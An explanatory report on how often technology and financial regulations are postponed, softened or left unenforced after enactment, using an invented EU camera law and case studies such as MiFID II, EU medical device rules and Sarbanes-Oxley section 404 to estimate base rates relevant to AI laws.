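# How often major technology regulations are delayed or weakened after enactment, and what this implies for AI laws

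## What can slip after a law is passed, and what a base rate is

Technology regulations are laws that set duties for the firms that make, sell or run a technology, such as testing a product before sale or reporting a security breach. Few of them bind anyone at enactment, when a legislature formally adopts them. Legislators usually leave a gap of months or years so that firms can prepare and public bodies can write the detailed rules. The gap also gives legislators time to reconsider. Some laws start later than planned, some lose duties, and some start on time under a regulator that does not enforce them. Others start on time and later become stricter. How often each of these happens matters to anyone planning around the newer laws on artificial intelligence, because many of their start dates are still in the future.

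### From adoption to the first fine

The Home Camera Act, an invented European law, puts ten duties on makers of internet-connected cameras. These include encrypting video, fixing security flaws within a month, and deleting old recordings. Legislators adopt the law in March 2031 and set the duties to start on 1 July 2033.

| Stage | What happens | Who can hold it up |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Legislators agree the final text | Nobody: the count starts here |
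| Entry into force | The act becomes part of the law, weeks after publication | Almost nobody |
| Implementing rules and standards | The European Commission defines adequate encryption; engineers write a test for it | The Commission, member states, the European Parliament, standards bodies |
| National laws | Each country names an inspector and sets fines | National governments and parliaments |
| Date of application | The ten duties bind | Legislators, by amending the act; courts, by suspending it |
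| Inspection | The inspector opens cases | The inspector, for want of staff, money or will |
| Penalty | A camera maker receives the first fine | The inspector, and courts on appeal |

A law legally exists once it enters into force, and in the EU that date has little room to slip. It is the twentieth day after publication unless the text names another date. The European Parliament's *Joint Handbook* (2023), the EU institutions' shared drafting manual, bars drafters from tying it to a date that another act will set. The date of application, when the duties bind, can come much later. EASA's *What do 'enter into force' and 'applicability' mean in the Cover Regulation?* (2018), a help page from the EU's aviation safety agency, describes a regulation that entered into force on 21 March 2017 but set its dates of application in a separate article. According to the drafting manual, such a gap gives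 new bodies time to set themselves up and gives the Commission time to adopt measures on which it must consult those bodies. A law may also set different dates for different articles, as the EU AI Act does in *Article 113*, which a 2026 regulation has already amended.

US rules have the same two dates under other names. A final rule from a US agency normally takes effect at least 30 days after publication, or 60 days for significant and major rules, and the notice may set separate compliance dates. According to the Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013), several institutions can interrupt this process. A White House office reviews significant rules before publication. Congress can void a new rule by passing a resolution that the president signs. A court can set a rule aside and return it to the agency, which may then have to start again with a new proposal.

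Between the two dates, someone has to write the implementing rules, the detailed provisions a law needs to work in practice. The European Commission's *Implementing acts* describes two routes. For an implementing act, the Commission must usually consult a committee on which every member state sits. For a delegated act, which fills in or adjusts a law within limits the law sets, the Commission consults national experts and adopts the text. Either the Parliament or the Council of the EU (the member states' governments) can then stop the act by objecting within two months, a period they can extend once, as the Council's *Delegated and implementing acts* explains.

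Harmonised standards are voluntary European technical standards, and firms that follow them are presumed to comply with the law. Three private organisations, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, write them at the Commission's request, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised standards*. If the encryption test for home cameras comes late, the duty to encrypt still applies from 1 July 2033, but each maker has to find its own way to prove that it complies. That is awkward and expensive, and it gives firms a respectable reason to ask for more time.

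The need for national laws depends on the type of EU act. A regulation applies directly in every member state, though it may still leave penalties to national law (EUR-Lex, *Regulation*). A directive binds firms only through transposition, when member states pass national laws to give it effect. If a government misses the deadline, the Commission sends a formal letter and then a formal request to comply, each usually with two months to answer. It can then take the case to the Court of Justice, which may impose a financial penalty (European Commission, *Infringement procedure*). The procedure is slow, with 72% of the cases over missing or partial transposition in 2023 running past the Commission's own one-year benchmark (European Court of Auditors, 2024).

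With seven stages, even a well-run law can easily go off plan at one of them. If each stage had a 90% chance of going to plan, independently of the rest, all seven would do so only 48% of the time (0.9⁷). The political scientists Pressman and Wildavsky made a similar calculation for a US federal programme in Oakland. They counted the points at which somebody had to give clearance and found that the chance of success fell sharply as those points increased, according to the summary of *Implementation* on Contemporary Thinkers. This calculation is too pessimistic for most laws, because people who fail to get clearance can try again, the stages are not independent, and a duty can take effect even if a standard is late. It is more useful as a warning against judging a timetable one stage at a time.

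### Delay, softening and forbearance

A delay occurs when a duty becomes binding later than the date in the law as enacted. If legislators decide in January 2033 to move the encryption duty from July 2033 to July 2034, that is a delay. It is also a deferral, which is a delay by formal decision of a legislature, a regulator or a standard setter. US agencies can defer duties too. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules* mentions their attempts to push back the effective date or compliance deadlines of rules they have already published.

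Delays also happen without a deferral. A court might suspend the encryption duty for eight months while it hears a manufacturer's complaint. If the Home Camera Act were a directive, one country might pass its national law nine months late, which would give camera makers there nine more months to comply even though nobody had decided to delay the duty.

Softening makes the law less demanding. Legislators soften the act if they drop the duty to delete old recordings, exempt makers with fewer than fifty staff, or halve the maximum fine. Strengthening is the opposite, for instance extending the act to video doorbells. One amendment can do several of these things. For example, legislators might give small firms another year, remove one duty and raise the maximum fine. A fair count records each change separately, so that an amendment that also strengthens the act isn't counted only as a delay or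 a softening.

Forbearance is a regulator's choice, announced or silent, not to enforce a legal duty that is already in effect. The Congressional Research Service's *A Primer on the Reviewability of Agency Delay and Enforcement Discretion* (2014) gives a clear example from American health care. Minimum coverage requirements for health plans took effect in January 2014, but the responsible agency announced that it would not enforce them against certain plans for at least a year. The Research Service calls this a kind of delay, but it differs from delay in the sense used above because the duty started on time and breaking it remained unlawful.

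American courts also treat missed rulemaking deadlines and decisions not to enforce differently. When an agency misses a deadline for writing a rule, a judge can order it to act, after weighing factors such as danger to health and the agency's competing priorities. When an agency declines to enforce, judges must presume under the Supreme Court's decision in *Heckler v. Chaney* that they may not review the choice. One reason the Court gave was that an agency lacks the resources to pursue every technical violation.

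Deferrals are documented, but a regulator that quietly opens no cases may leave no record. In *How Agencies Choose Whether to Enforce the Law* (2017), Nielson interviewed and surveyed US agencies about waivers, exemptions and decisions not to prosecute, and found that practice varied in who took part, what steps they followed and how far the relief reached. Nielson also noted that there was little empirical work on the subject. Any count of forbearance therefore probably includes only the announced cases and is too low.

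### Counting laws or counting duties

If the encryption duty in the Home Camera Act is deferred by one year and the other nine duties start on time, the rate of delay depends on what is counted. The rate is 100% if we count laws, since the only law in the example has a delay, and 10% if we count duties. The average delay across all ten duties is 1.2 months. All three figures are correct, so a writer who wants to show that regulation always slips, or that it hardly ever does, can pick the one that suits.

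The choice also distorts comparisons between laws. If every duty had a 5% chance of moving, independently of the others, a law with ten duties would have a 40% chance of at least one move, and a law with forty duties an 87% chance. Long laws would look far less reliable than short ones even though each duty was equally likely to move. In practice, legislators often move duties in blocks, which reduces the difference but doesn't remove it.

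Other units of counting raise similar problems. Three successive deferrals of one law might count as one delayed law or as three events. A directive might count as one EU law or, across the 27 member states, as up to 27 national laws with their own dates. Duties also differ in importance, and the one duty that was delayed may be the one that mattered most to camera owners.

The right unit depends on the question. A journalist asking whether legislators will reopen an act needs the rate per law, while a company that faces one particular duty needs the rate per duty. If every law in the count has the same number of duties, the rate per duty can never be higher than the rate per law. Quoting a rate per law as the odds for each duty is a mistake.

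### Base rates and reference classes

A base rate is the share of comparable past cases in which an outcome occurred. If 18 of 60 comparable laws started late, the base rate of a late start is 30%. The comparable cases, here the 60 laws, are called the reference class.

A forecaster could instead begin with the details of the Home Camera Act, such as the mood in parliament, the state of the encryption standard and the strength of the camera lobby. Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, called such evidence case data and argued that people rely on it too heavily, even when it is scanty, and neglect what happened in similar cases. One result is what they named the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long a project will take despite long experience of overruns. A late delivery, a strike or bad weather can each delay a building, and though each is unlikely, at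 least one may well occur. Their remedy, now known as the outside view, is to ask how long such projects usually take before asking what might go wrong with this one. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, traced the same error to a tendency to treat every problem as unique. They gave an example from Kahneman's own experience, reprinted in *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote*. In 1976 he and a team writing a school curriculum guessed that they needed another 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert about similar teams. The expert recalled that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team finished about eight years later.

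Construction projects are an imperfect comparison for laws. A building is late unless people finish it on time, but a law's start date arrives automatically unless someone with the power to move it does so. The planning fallacy applies more directly to the work of implementing a law, such as writing standards and hiring inspectors. There is therefore no reason to assume that laws slip as often as construction projects do, and the frequency has to be estimated from laws themselves.

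A base rate depends on which laws are counted. Kahneman and Tversky illustrated the choice with the example of predicting a new novel's sales. One could look at all novels, which gives plenty of data but mixes very different books, or at the same author's earlier books, which are more similar but few. The Home Camera Act likewise belongs to the classes of all technology laws, EU product laws, and EU product laws that need a new standard. Suppose 18 of 60 laws in the widest class started late, and 3 of 4 in the narrowest. The narrowest class seems more relevant, but four laws are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 19% to 99% for the four laws, compared with about 19% to 43% for the sixty.

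The forecaster then adjusts for the details of the case. Kahneman and Tversky advised moving from the class average towards one's own impression only as far as such impressions have proved reliable. A forecaster who starts from 30%, has the impression after reading the file that 80% is right, and trusts such impressions about halfway would settle on 55%. If those impressions had shown no predictive value in the past, the forecast would stay at 30%. Kahneman and Tversky suggested this method to improve practice and said that nobody had yet evaluated it systematically.

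### Laws too young to judge

The share of laws that have been amended doesn't account for how long each law has existed. It counts an unamended law the same way whether the law is fifteen months or fifteen years old. Medical statisticians face the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, and their methods also apply to laws.

*Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark and colleagues, 2003) defines the hazard as the rate at which an event happens at a given time among those who have reached that time without it. For a law, it is the chance of a change in a given month or year if the law has not changed before. If legislators amend 2 of 20 laws in the first year after enactment, the hazard for that year is 10%. If they amend 6 of the remaining 18 in the next year, it is 33%. If the hazard rises as a law's start date approaches, two years without a change would not show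 that the law is safe from later ones.

Censoring is the statisticians' word for cases whose outcome is still unknown, typically because, as *Bayes factors for two-group comparisons in Cox regression* (2025) puts it, the study ends before anyone observes the event. Continue the example. After two years 12 of the 20 laws stand unchanged, but 4 of those 12 are only two years old, so nobody can know how their third year will go. Of the 8 older ones, legislators amend 2 in the third year, a hazard of 25%. The chance that a law gets through all three years unchanged is then

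0.90 × 0.67 × 0.75 = 0.45,

which puts the chance of a change within three years at 55%. Simply dividing the 10 amended laws by all 20 gives 50%, which is too low because it treats the four young laws as safe. Leaving those four out gives 10 of 16, or 63%, which is too high because it throws away the two years they did survive. The method assumes that young laws will go on to behave as older ones did at the same age. For AI laws, nearly all of them young, that assumption carries a lot of weight.

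A forecast for the Home Camera Act, or for a real law, comes down to four quantities:

- The chance that a start date moves, with the unit stated: any duty in the law, or one particular duty.
- The length of the move, among the cases that moved. A 30% chance of a twelve-month deferral averages out at 3.6 months, but no camera maker would ever see a start date 3.6 months late.
- The chance of softening within a stated number of years, with strengthening counted alongside it.
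- The time from the date of application to the first penalty, where laws that have yet to produce a fine enter as censored cases.

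## New laws that move the start date: MiFID II and other cases

The simplest way to defer a law is to pass a second one that changes the start date and can leave the rest unchanged. The European Parliament and the Council have passed such amendments to laws on share trading, medical devices, deforestation and company reporting, and in 2026 to the AI Act. The US Congress passed one to a law on train brakes.

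### From warning to new date

A postponement usually starts with a warning from someone who has to make the law work, such as a regulator whose computer systems are behind schedule, a body that certifies products, or the firms themselves. A regulator's warning probably counts for more than a firm's, because firms have an obvious interest in more time. Markets Media's *Industry warned to keep working on MiFID II* quoted a consultant, Cian O'Braonain, who remembered similar talk of delaying an earlier EU duty to report derivatives trades. No delay came, and firms had three months to get ready. O'Braonain pointed out that this time the regulator was the one asking for a delay.

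The next step in the EU is a formal proposal, which only the Commission can make. Much of the bargaining may be over by then. Parliament's negotiators accepted the MiFID II delay more than two months before the Commission formally proposed it. Citeline's *European Parliament Calls For Risk-Related Extensions Under MDR And IVDR* reported that when the medical device rules ran into problems a second time, a parliamentary committee told the Commission to make a proposal quickly, "given that a deferral is inevitable".

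Parliament and Council can then shorten their usual procedure. EU law normally gives national parliaments eight weeks to examine a draft, but the two institutions waived this period for medical devices in 2020. Parliament can also vote under an urgent procedure. The amendment has to be in force before the old start date, because otherwise the duties apply and firms that aren't ready are breaking the law until legislators change it. So a postponement often takes effect on the day of publication or the day after, instead of the usual twentieth day after publication.

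A law that changes only dates leaves much less to negotiate than one that revises content. Opponents of the original law get some relief, and its supporters keep every duty in it. The Commission can skip the impact assessment, its study of costs and benefits, by arguing that the substance hasn't changed. The approaching date also puts pressure on lawmakers, since voting the amendment down would leave firms facing duties that the regulator itself may have called unworkable.

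On 26 February 2025 the European Commission proposed two amendments to the same pair of EU sustainability directives, one to move their dates and one to cut their content. Parliament and Council adopted the new dates in 47 days and the cuts in 363 days.

### MiFID II

MiFID II is the EU's main rulebook for trading in shares, bonds and derivatives. Legislators adopted it in May 2014, after the financial crisis, as a directive and an accompanying regulation. Among other things, it introduced rules for high-frequency trading, wider reporting of trades and stronger protection for investors. Because they knew it was complicated, legislators allowed 30 months before it applied, instead of the usual 18 to 24, and set the start date for 3 January 2017.

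On 2 October 2015 Steven Maijoor, chair of the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, wrote to the Commission that several systems would not be ready in time. His letter, *Implementation timeline for MIFID/MiFIR* (Maijoor, 2015), listed the systems for data that identify each financial instrument, transaction reporting, parts of the market transparency rules, and the reporting of positions in commodity derivatives. Industry and supervisors had to overhaul their systems, but the technical rules describing what to build would probably come into force only a few months before the start date. Maijoor did not publish the letter at first, to avoid "confusion and speculation".

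ESMA saw three ways to delay MiFID II, according to *ESMA raises the prospect of a delay in MiFID II implementation*, by the law firm CMS. Legislators could amend MiFID II itself, the Commission could put later dates into the technical rules under it, or national supervisors could agree among themselves on a later date. An agreement among supervisors would have been the most flexible option, but it would have given no legal certainty, and countries might have taken different approaches. ESMA preferred an amendment, partly because the old rulebook was due to lapse on the day the new one began, which could have left a gap. Legislators had also already moved dates in the first MiFID, according to an ESMA note quoted by JWG, a firm that tracks financial regulation.

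Members of the European Parliament criticised the idea of a delay when it became public in November 2015. According to the futures industry association FIA (2015), Parliament's negotiating team accepted a one-year delay within weeks in exchange for quick completion of the technical rules, and its lead negotiator, Markus Ferber, also asked for a clear plan for the computer systems.

The European Commission formally proposed the delay on 10 February 2016. Its *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) attributed the need for a delay mainly to the central database of financial instruments, which had to link ESMA, national supervisors and about 300 trading venues. Most of its systems had to be built from scratch. Without the database, supervisors could not say precisely which instruments the law covered or which traded often enough to face the stricter transparency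 rules.

Most of the investor protection rules did not depend on the database, and the Commission considered letting them start on time. It decided against this because firms would have had to reorganise in stages, officials would have had to separate the duties that were ready from those that were not, and the change would have required transitional rules. The delay therefore applied to all of MiFID II, including duties that could have started in January 2017. A count of delayed duties would include them all, although the stated reason for the delay applied to only some.

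Parliament voted on the delay on 7 June 2016, and the Council decided on 17 June. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2016/1034* (2016) moved MiFID II's start date to 3 January 2018. It also extended the 3 July 2016 deadline for national laws by a year, which the Commission had not proposed to change. The directive entered into force on 1 July, two days before that deadline. Mondaq's *MiFID II implementation delayed to 2018* noted that parts of the EU's market abuse rules were also delayed because they used definitions from MiFID II.

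Legislators did more than change the dates. They also added an exemption for non-financial companies that trade through direct electronic access to a trading venue to reduce the risks of their own business. CMS had predicted in 2015 that lobbyists would try to use the delay to reopen the text. The explanations of vote in the European Parliament's *Märkte für Finanzinstrumente* (2016) record that Martina Anderson, a left-wing member who voted against the amendment, accepted the reasons for postponing but complained that the finance lobby had tried to use the delay to weaken the rules. Brando Benifei, a social democrat who voted in favour, called it a technical measure. Judging by the adopted text, the amendment did weaken the rules, but only in a narrow area.

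MiFID II started on its second date. The larger relaxations came later and fell mainly on two sets of duties, research and reporting.

Before MiFID II, fund managers commonly received research from brokers as part of the price of trading. MiFID II made them pay for the two separately. In 2021 legislators allowed joint payment again for research on companies worth no more than €1 billion. *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council amending Directive 2014/65/EU* (2021) presents the change as help for smaller companies after the pandemic. Research kept declining, so a 2024 law removed the size limit. *Commission Delegated Directive (EU) .../... amending Delegated Directive (EU) 2017/593* (2026) adjusted the detailed rules to match from 6 June 2026. Firms also have new duties to tell clients how they pay and to assess the quality of the research every year. The law firm McCann FitzGerald,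 in *The Long and Winding Road (Back) to Bundling*, called the return to joint payment a "significant policy reversal" that might come too late, because experienced analysts had already left the industry.

Legislators also softened MiFID II's reporting duties in stages. The law required trading venues and investment firms to publish reports on how well they executed clients' orders, but hardly anyone read them. Legislators suspended the venues' reports in 2021 and abolished both kinds in the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/790* (2024). Member states had 18 months to put the change into national law, so some firms would have had to keep publishing the reports in the meantime. ESMA therefore used forbearance until the change took legal effect, telling national supervisors that it did not expect them to prioritise enforcement, as DLA Piper (2024) reported. Britain had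 inherited the same rules and dropped the reports sooner, from 1 December 2021, according to the FCA's *Changes to UK MIFID's conduct and organisational requirements* (2021).

The 2021 amendment also ended mandatory service reports for many professional clients and narrowed commodity position limits to the largest contracts and agricultural ones. The 2024 reform, however, strengthened some rules. It banned payment for order flow, in which a broker takes money for sending clients' orders to a particular venue, and required trading venues to supply data to a shared EU price feed.

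The link between the 2016 delay and these later cuts seems weak. The delay was about databases. Legislators relaxed the research rules years after the start because research was shrinking, and they dropped the execution reports because nobody used them. Legislators have more reasons to postpone a complicated law and to trim it later, which may explain most of the connection.

### Medical devices

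The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation, which tightened checks on products from surgical gloves to pacemakers, was due to apply from 26 May 2020. The EU took three weeks to delay it by a year. According to Simmons & Simmons' *The EU Medical Devices Regulation (MDR) has been postponed*, the Commission proposed the delay on 3 April 2020, Parliament agreed on 17 April and the Council on 22 April, and the amendment appeared in the official journal on 24 April.

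The stated reason for the delay was the pandemic. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2020) cites the burden on hospitals and authorities and the need for a steady supply of masks and intensive care equipment. These were good reasons, but not the only ones. Citeline's *EU's MDR One-Year Delay Now Official As Amending Regulation Is Published* pointed out that manufacturers had already been lobbying for the same one-year delay for about a year. Their lobbying might have failed without the pandemic.

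The regulation began to apply on 26 May 2021, with a transitional period for devices approved under the old rules. In 2023 legislators extended that period too, to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk class. They also dropped the date after which sellers would have had to withdraw older stock, as the European Commission's *Medical Devices regulations* explains. This time the delay arose because the notified bodies, the organisations that certify devices, could not keep up with the work.

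Legislators also delayed parts of a sister regulation on diagnostic tests, such as blood tests. The regulation generally applied from 26 May 2022 as planned, but shortly beforehand legislators staggered the deadlines for many existing tests. Parliament backed this change by 697 votes to 6, according to Citeline's *IVDR Amending Proposal And New Transition Provisions Due To Be Formally Adopted*. Legislators extended the deadlines again in 2024, and the last now fall at the end of 2027, 2028 or 2029, according to Crowell & Moring's *European Commission proposes simplifying the rules*.

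On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed to lighten the requirements of both regulations. The repeated extensions had not been enough, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *Medical devices*. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes the aim as faster access to safe devices and a more competitive industry. Parliament's health committee largely kept the proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The TÜV-Verband, the German association of testing companies, warned in *Medizinprodukte* that the member states' version would leave safety gaps by reducing independent checks. Its members sell such checks, but the warning may still be right. Parliament planned to vote in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026), almost a year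 after the proposal, whereas the first change of date had taken three weeks.

### Deforestation, sustainability and train brakes

The EU's 2023 deforestation regulation bars companies from selling coffee, cocoa, palm oil, wood and several other goods in the EU unless they can trace them to land not deforested since 2020. It was due to apply to larger firms from 30 December 2024. On 2 October 2024 the Commission proposed delaying it by a year, citing uneven preparation and complaints from trading partners. Parliament tried to add a category of "no risk" countries with lighter duties, but the Council refused, and Parliament dropped the idea so that the delay could become law in time. The EU published the delay as Regulation (EU) 2024/3234 a week before the original start date.

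A year later, in October 2025, problems with the regulation's computer system led the Commission to propose keeping the date for larger firms but giving them six months without enforcement. Parliament and Council instead postponed the date a second time, to 30 December 2026 for larger firms and 30 June 2027 for the smallest. Regulation (EU) 2025/2650 also softened the law by removing printed products such as books and ending the duty of most companies further down the supply chain to file their own statements. It required the Commission to review the burden on firms by 30 April 2026, before the main duties started.

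The delay to the sustainability directives had a different purpose, which was to give legislators time to soften them. One directive requires large companies to report on their environmental and social effects. The other requires the largest companies to look for harm in their supply chains and act on it. The "stop-the-clock" directive, (EU) 2025/794, postponed reporting for the second group of companies from 2026 to 2028 and the first supply chain duties from July 2027 to July 2028. The Commission reasoned that firms shouldn't spend money preparing for duties that legislators were about to change. The start date stayed the same for companies that had already begun reporting.

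Directive (EU) 2026/470 made the cuts in February 2026. It limited the reporting duty to companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover, and the supply chain duty to those with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion. It also removed the supply chain directive's requirement to adopt a climate transition plan and delayed that directive's start again, to July 2029.

In the American case, railroads met the requirement in full, but five years late. In 2008, after a train collision in Chatsworth, California, killed 25 people, Congress ordered railroads to install positive train control, which brakes a train automatically if the driver misses a signal or goes too fast. The deadline was 31 December 2015. Railroads said that the technology and the radio frequencies it needed had taken longer than expected, and several warned that they would stop carrying passengers and hazardous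 chemicals on 1 January rather than break the law. In response, on 29 October 2015 Congress moved the deadline to the end of 2018 and let the Federal Railroad Administration, the safety regulator, grant up to two more years to railroads that met milestones. Most railroads needed the extra time. Congress didn't move the deadline again, and in December 2020 the regulator announced that the system was working on all of the roughly 57,500 miles of track that required it.

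### How often proposals succeed, and what comes next

These cases, together with the first MiFID, contain ten postponements by formal amendment.

| Law | Proposed | Adopted | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First MiFID | June 2005 | April 2006 | April 2006 | November 2007 |
| Train control (US) | October 2015 | October 2015 | December 2015 | December 2018, or up to 2020 |
| MiFID II | February 2016 | June 2016 | January 2017 | January 2018 |
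| Medical devices | April 2020 | April 2020 | May 2020 | May 2021 |
| Diagnostic tests | October 2021 | January 2022 | From May 2022 | 2025 to 2027 |
| Medical devices, older products | January 2023 | March 2023 | May 2024 | End of 2027 or 2028 |
| Diagnostic tests, again | January 2024 | June 2024 | From May 2025 | End of 2027, 2028 or 2029 |
| Deforestation | October 2024 | December 2024 | December 2024 | December 2025 |
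| Sustainability directives | February 2025 | April 2025 | 2026 and July 2027 | 2028 and July 2028 |
| Deforestation, again | October 2025 | December 2025 | December 2025 | December 2026 |

All nine EU proposals became law before the old start date, with a median of about eleven weeks from proposal to adoption. With only nine cases, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 66% to 100%, and a standard correction for small samples (adding one success and one failure) gives an estimate of 91%. Even that is probably somewhat high, because four of the nine proposals concern the same pair of medical laws, and because a failed proposal causes no delay and so is easier to miss.

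The rate applies only once a formal proposal exists. The derivatives reporting delay that O'Braonain remembered never got past discussion, and many other requests for more time must have ended the same way. American bills are an even weaker signal, since any member of Congress can introduce one. For example, a 2013 Senate bill to extend the train control deadline failed, but Congress passed an extension two years later.

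The ten postponements cover eight laws, if the two sustainability directives count separately. Legislators later postponed six of the eight again or softened them (75%, with a 95% interval from about 35% to 97%). They further postponed the laws on medical devices, diagnostic tests, deforestation and supply chains, and cut duties in MiFID II and the reporting directive without another general postponement. The other two are the train control law, if the extra years built into the 2015 amendment don't count as a second postponement, and the first MiFID, which legislators eventually replaced with the stricter MiFID II.

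The 75% figure combines changes that came at very different intervals after the first postponement. The deforestation regulation was delayed again within a year, while the main cuts to MiFID II came almost five years after its postponement. There is also no comparable figure for laws that were not postponed. If legislators eventually weaken most complicated laws, a postponement may add little to the risk.

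These figures don't show how common delay is, because the table includes only laws that were postponed. Estimating how often start dates move requires a list of laws chosen without regard to whether they started late.

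## Financial reporting rules and their repeated deferrals

Financial reporting offers something close to such a list. Two private boards write most of the rules on how companies calculate and publish their profits and debts. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) covers the United States, and the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) covers most other large economies. Each standard contains a start date. The board, or occasionally a regulator, has to publish an amendment to change that date, normally with reasons, so every deferral is documented. Standards that started on time are just as easy to find, so a count can include both without guesswork.

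Start dates are tied to companies' financial years. For example, a rule for financial years ending on or after 15 November 2004 first applies to a company whose financial year is the calendar year in its report for the year ending 31 December 2004.

### Sarbanes-Oxley section 404

The United States deferred one financial reporting duty six times, then exempted the companies that had received the deferrals. The duty comes from Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 covers internal controls, the checks a company uses to keep its accounts accurate, such as having a second person approve each payment. Management must report every year on whether the controls work, and the company's outside auditor must examine the controls and report too.

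Congress left the start dates to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. In June 2003 the SEC chose financial years ending on or after 15 June 2004 for larger companies and 15 April 2005 for smaller ones, meaning those with less than $75 million of publicly held shares. It then postponed the date for smaller companies six times, in *Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting and Certification of Disclosure* (2004), two 2005 releases of the same name, *Internal Control Over Financial Reporting in Exchange Act Periodic Reports* (2006), and that release's successors of 2008 and 2009. Mondaq's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act Section 404(b)* also counted six delays. The dates below are for smaller companies, and each means financial years ending on or after the 15th of that month.

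| SEC decision | Management's report | Auditor's report | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2003 (original) | April 2005 | April 2005 | |
| February 2004 | July 2005 | July 2005 | Audit standard unfinished |
| March 2005 | July 2006 | July 2006 | Guidance for small companies on its way |
| September 2005 | July 2007 | July 2007 | Guidance still not ready |
| December 2006 | December 2007 | December 2008 | Audit standard under revision |
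| June 2008 | Unchanged | December 2009 | Study of costs under way |
| October 2009 | Unchanged | June 2010 | Study only just out |

The first extension covered large companies too. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), an audit regulator created by the Act, was still working on the standard for checking controls. In January 2004 Microsoft and four other companies told the SEC that nobody could prepare properly from a draft. The SEC gave large companies five more months, and in November 2004 it gave those with less than $700 million of publicly held shares another 45 days to file their first reports. After that, large US companies had to comply.

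The two extensions of 2005 depended on COSO, a private committee that publishes a widely used framework for judging controls. COSO was preparing guidance for small companies and planned to publish it that summer. In March the SEC gave small companies another year but warned them not to use the extension as a reason to slow down. By September COSO had not published even a draft, and the SEC granted another year, partly to keep small companies from spending money too early. Some had already done so. Pendleton County Bank had paid about $40,000 to consultants and outside vendors and expected to need another 1,600 hours of staff time.

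COSO published the guidance in July 2006, but by then the PCAOB had decided to revise its audit standard after complaints about cost. The SEC then set separate deadlines for the two reports, delaying management's by another five months and the auditor's by another seventeen. Management's report became compulsory for fiscal years ending on or after 15 December 2007, 32 months after the original deadline.

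In 2008 the SEC proposed a further one-year delay so it could study what the audits cost. It received 67 comments, split about evenly for and against, though 49 of them came from students at one university in Wisconsin. The US Chamber of Commerce supported the delay, and CalPERS, California's public pension fund, opposed it.

The SEC published its study on 2 October 2009, ten weeks before the duty was due to start, and granted six more months. One reason it gave was that many small companies might not have prepared because they were waiting for the study, so the previous extension had helped create the case for this one. The SEC (2009) quoted its chairman, Mary Schapiro, promising that "there will be no further Commission extensions".

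Schapiro was right, because Congress acted first. In July 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act, the main US response to the financial crisis, permanently exempted smaller companies from the auditor's report. According to the SEC's *Internal Control Over Financial Reporting in Exchange Act Periodic Reports* (2010), the exemption covered about 4,700 companies, which still had to publish management's report. The SEC had postponed the auditor's report six times, by 62 months in total, and no small company ever had to provide one.

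The deferrals probably made it easier for Congress to exempt small companies. These companies had never paid for the audit and their investors had never received it, so the exemption didn't take away anything investors already had. But complaints about cost led to both the deferrals and the exemption, so Congress might have exempted small companies even if the requirement had taken effect on time.

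How far section 404 was weakened depends on whether one counts companies or their market value. It took effect five months late for large companies, and half of it never took effect for small ones. Smaller companies made up about 44% of domestic companies reporting to the SEC in 2006, but the large companies that had to comply in full accounted for the overwhelming majority of stock market value.

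The exemption has since grown. Congress tied it to the SEC's definition of a larger company, known as an accelerated filer, so the SEC can widen it by changing the definition. Cooley's *SEC Amends 'Accelerated Filer' Definition to Exempt Low-Revenue Smaller Reporting Companies* (2020) describes one such change, which exempted smaller companies with annual revenue under $100 million. In May 2026 the SEC proposed a much larger change, which it estimated would newly exempt 26.7% of reporting companies from the auditor's report, according to Gibson Dunn's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Streamline and Recalibrate Filer Status Determinations*. Law professor Georgiev (2026) objected that lighter duties would become the permanent default for about 81% of domestic companies, and questioned whether Congress had given the SEC the power to go that far.

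A recent rule for audit firms followed a similar course. The PCAOB adopted a quality control standard in 2024, to take effect in December 2025, and later postponed it by a year. In 2026 it proposed removing several requirements, including one for the largest firms to have an outside expert evaluate their quality control systems, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB,'* (Bramwell, 2026) reported that the SEC approved the amended standard in early November, about six weeks before the new start date.

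### Counting the standards

The IASB numbers its new standards in sequence, and this numbering determines which standards belong on the list. By December 2026, the start dates of IFRS 1 to IFRS 17 had all passed.

| Standard | Original start | Final start | Reason for deferral |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFRS 1 to 8 (various topics) | 2004 to 2009 | Unchanged | |
| IFRS 9 (financial instruments) | January 2013 | January 2018 | Later parts unfinished |
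| IFRS 10 to 13 (group accounts, fair value) | January 2013 | Unchanged | |
| IFRS 14 (regulated prices) | January 2016 | Unchanged | |
| IFRS 15 (revenue) | January 2017 | January 2018 | Clarifications still to come; keeping in step with the FASB |
| IFRS 16 (leases) | January 2019 | Unchanged | |
| IFRS 17 (insurance contracts) | January 2021 | January 2023 | Amendments under way; insurers needed more time |

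The IASB deferred 3 of the 17 standards (18%), by a median of 24 months. All three deferrals applied to companies of every size. Because there are so few, the 95% interval for the underlying deferral rate runs from about 4% to 43%.

The five-year deferral of IFRS 9 was less serious than it looks, because companies had no finished standard to apply until July 2014. The IASB issued the standard in parts after the financial crisis, beginning in November 2009, with an initial start date of 2013. It moved the start to 2015, withdrew that date in 2013, and set 2018 only when it completed the standard. It let many insurers wait until 2023 to adopt IFRS 9 together with IFRS 17.

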